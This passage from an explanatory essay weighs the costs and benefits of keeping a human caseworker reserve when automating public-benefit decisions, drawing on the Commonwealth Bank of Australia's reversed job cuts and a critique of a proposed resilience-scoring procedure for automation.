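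A year's experience will rarely be so clear. If the agency learned only whether a serious suspension had occurred, waiting would save about £0.12 million instead of £0.8 million, because even a fragile system has no serious suspension in half of all years. Audits and drills make waiting more valuable because they can reveal weaknesses before a suspension occurs.

Waiting for information has no value if the agency already knows p, or if nothing it could learn would change its decision. If H were £1 million, for example, even a fragile system would cause only £0.5 million of expected harm a year, so the agency would dismiss the reserve whatever it learned.

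The value of waiting also disappears if the agency can reverse the dismissals at no cost. If it could rehire 20 trained caseworkers overnight, dismissing them now and rehiring them if necessary would cost £3 million in total, less than waiting. In this example, waiting is better if rebuilding the reserve costs more than £0.8 million, or £40,000 per caseworker. Recruitment, training and months of supervised work could easily cost that much.

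The agency could keep only some of the 20 caseworkers. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that some conclusions about option value change when a decision can be made in degrees. Keeping 15, for instance, would save £250,000 a year and still allow the agency to decide all 360 urgent claims on a day when nobody was absent.

### A reversal at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports instead that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team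 leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August, the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The union said management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with a payment.

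The bank could reverse its decision within weeks because the staff were still available. In Michigan, the layoffs had happened a year before MiDAS started. If the bank had collected call records for a few more months before the announcement, it would have had to pay 45 salaries for that time, but it might have avoided the dispute.

The case is weaker evidence that the technology had failed. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without human help. It also cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of outsourced chat workers had lost their jobs. The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports that the bank announced about 120 further job cuts in April 2026, though the union attributed only six to automation. The bank may have correctly predicted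 that the work would be automated but expected it too soon. The chatbot's resolution rate also measures its performance on ordinary days and doesn't show who would answer customers if it stopped.

### Scoring resilience before automating

Three researchers at the AI laboratory of Santander, a bank, have proposed a procedure that includes these risks in the decision to automate a job (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, *When Not to Automate*, 2026). Automation must first offer a net benefit of at least 15%. The job then receives scores between 0 and 1 for four risks: lost knowledge, reduced resilience, regulation and lost trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation, as does a weighted average of 0.60 or more.

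The resilience score, in which a higher number means more risk, is

RR = 0.35 × RC + 0.35 × AD + 0.30 × CR

RC covers recovery and depends on whether a manual backup exists and how long the organisation can tolerate an interruption. AD covers new threats and how often cases go to a person. CR rises with the number of other automated systems that depend on the job, up to five.

The procedure makes managers consider resilience before they commit themselves, and it leaves a record that an auditor can check. The weights and thresholds are harder to defend. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set them by consensus within their laboratory and acknowledge that they have no validation results yet. They found that a threshold would have to move by at least 14% to change the outcome of any of their four invented examples. This shows that the examples weren't borderline, but not that the thresholds are in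 the right place.

In one of their own examples, a loan approval job with a tolerance of 24 hours and three dependent systems scores 0.61 and passes the resilience test, even though it has no manual fallback. Adding a manual backup would reduce any job's score by only 0.10, less than removing two dependent systems would. The benefits agency's model would score about 0.58 without a reserve and 0.48 with one, assuming the same tolerance and number of dependent systems, no detection of new threats and 5% of claims referred to people. It would pass either way, although without the reserve every urgent claimant would have to wait for the system to return. The score also records only whether a backup exists, so two caseworkers would count as much as 20.

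Another part of the formula appears to be reversed. A job's risk score falls by about 0.17 if the people in it detect new threats, which makes the job look safer to automate. But losing those people should make an organisation less resilient, as the paper argues elsewhere.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also assume that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable and organisations maintain their manual procedures. Over five years, that reduction would cancel the entire penalty for having no manual backup. Their score for lost knowledge rises each year because people get less practice, but the resilience score does not account for the effect of that loss on the backup.

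The paper also measures "automation debt", the share of a process's working time that the organisation has automated. A warning appears at 80%, unless regulation requires a person at some step. In a loan process with five equal steps, four of them automated, one legally required reviewer removes the warning, even though that reviewer may be unable to do the other four steps by hand. The benefits agency would learn more from measuring its reserve directly, such as by how many days it can keep urgent claims on time.

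### When safeguards do more harm than good

Heavy requirements could delay a system that makes better decisions than people do. *Technology and Public Law*, which is mostly about automation's failures, accepts that automated systems are faster and cheaper and may be more consistent. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers get 5% of claims wrong and the model gets 2% wrong. Delaying the model for a year would then cause 18,000 additional wrong decisions. If p is 0.2 and suspensions last ten days, the reserve protects an average of 720 urgent claimants a year from delay. Delaying the model for a year to set up the reserve would be worthwhile only if one delayed urgent claim did at least 25 times as much harm as one wrong decision.

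This is a strong argument against making organisations wait for perfect safeguards. It is much weaker against the reserve, because an agency that adopts early can start using the model while all 100 caseworkers are still employed, and only has to delay the dismissals.

Fixed costs can also favour large organisations. An agency a tenth of the size would save about £400,000 a year if all its costs fell in proportion. Auditing 100 decisions a day would cost more than half of that, compared with about 5% of the larger agency's saving. A small lender or local council might give up on automation, or buy the whole service from a large supplier that can spread the cost over many customers. If many chose to buy, more services would depend on the same supplier.

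Without a duty to keep a reserve, competition can favour contractors that don't have one. If two contractors bid to run the benefits service, the one without a reserve can bid £1 million less, and the agency may not notice that the reserve is missing until the first suspension. A duty that applied to both would stop the careful contractor from losing the bid because of its reserve.

A reserve can also preserve a bad manual process. If caseworkers used to treat self-employed people unfairly, keeping the old procedures ready would bring the unfairness back during every suspension. Managers and unions may defend the reserve for reasons unrelated to claimants. The agency should test its caseworkers' decisions for accuracy as it tests the model's, and change the manual procedure when the results are poor.

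### Ways to reduce the cost

The table compares four ways to reduce or share the cost of a full reserve, using the agency's figures.

| Approach | Cost to the agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate duty: 10 caseworkers and a fixed rule that approves half of claims | £500,000 a year, plus the rule's upkeep | Falls behind in a large surge |
| Reserve of 20 shared by three agencies | About £333,000 a year | Too small if all three need it at once |
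| Phased reduction from 100 caseworkers to 20 | £833,000 once if 20 leave each month; £2.5 million if 20 leave each quarter | Ends with the same £1 million reserve |
| Insurance for £5 million of harm, with p at 0.2 | At least £1 million a year | Pays money but decides no claims |

A proportionate duty would depend on the harm an interruption could cause. A company that automates invoice entry might need only a queue, while the benefits agency would have to keep the wait for urgent claims within one day. If the duty specified that time limit rather than the number of staff, the agency could use the fixed rule to halve its reserve. The smaller agency could audit ten decisions a day and judge them in batches of 100. A fault that raised its error rate to 10% would take 12.5 days to cause 240 additional wrong decisions, so if caseworkers checked the decisions each day, they could still detect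 the fault before then from a ten-day batch. Organisations may understate the harm their systems could do, so someone else needs to check their assessments.

If the three agencies sharing a reserve of caseworkers use different suppliers, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a ten-day suspension in a year, another agency would need the reserve during only about 3% of suspensions. If all three use the same model and it is suspended, each gets enough caseworkers for 160 claims a day, less than half of its urgent claims. The caseworkers also have to know three sets of procedures and have working accounts at all three agencies.

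If the benefits agency cuts staff in phases, it can use what it learns in the first months. It could let the first 20 caseworkers go only after a month of satisfactory audits, and the next 20 after a successful drill. The remaining caseworkers could investigate appeals or check more decisions. Monthly steps seem reasonable, because quarterly ones would use up most of the first year's saving. Each step should be small enough that the remaining staff could cope if audit results became poor.

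Insurance is the weakest substitute for the reserve. A premium that covered only the expected loss would cost as much as the 20 caseworkers, before the insurer added its expenses and profit. The payout would arrive after claimants had gone without food or lost their homes. An insurer might also refuse to cover the withdrawal of a popular model, because many customers would claim at once.

Insurance is more useful for losses that money can make up for, such as bank charges and interest after a late payment. An insurer could also offer a lower premium to organisations that run unannounced drills, which would give their finance directors a reason to pay for the drills.
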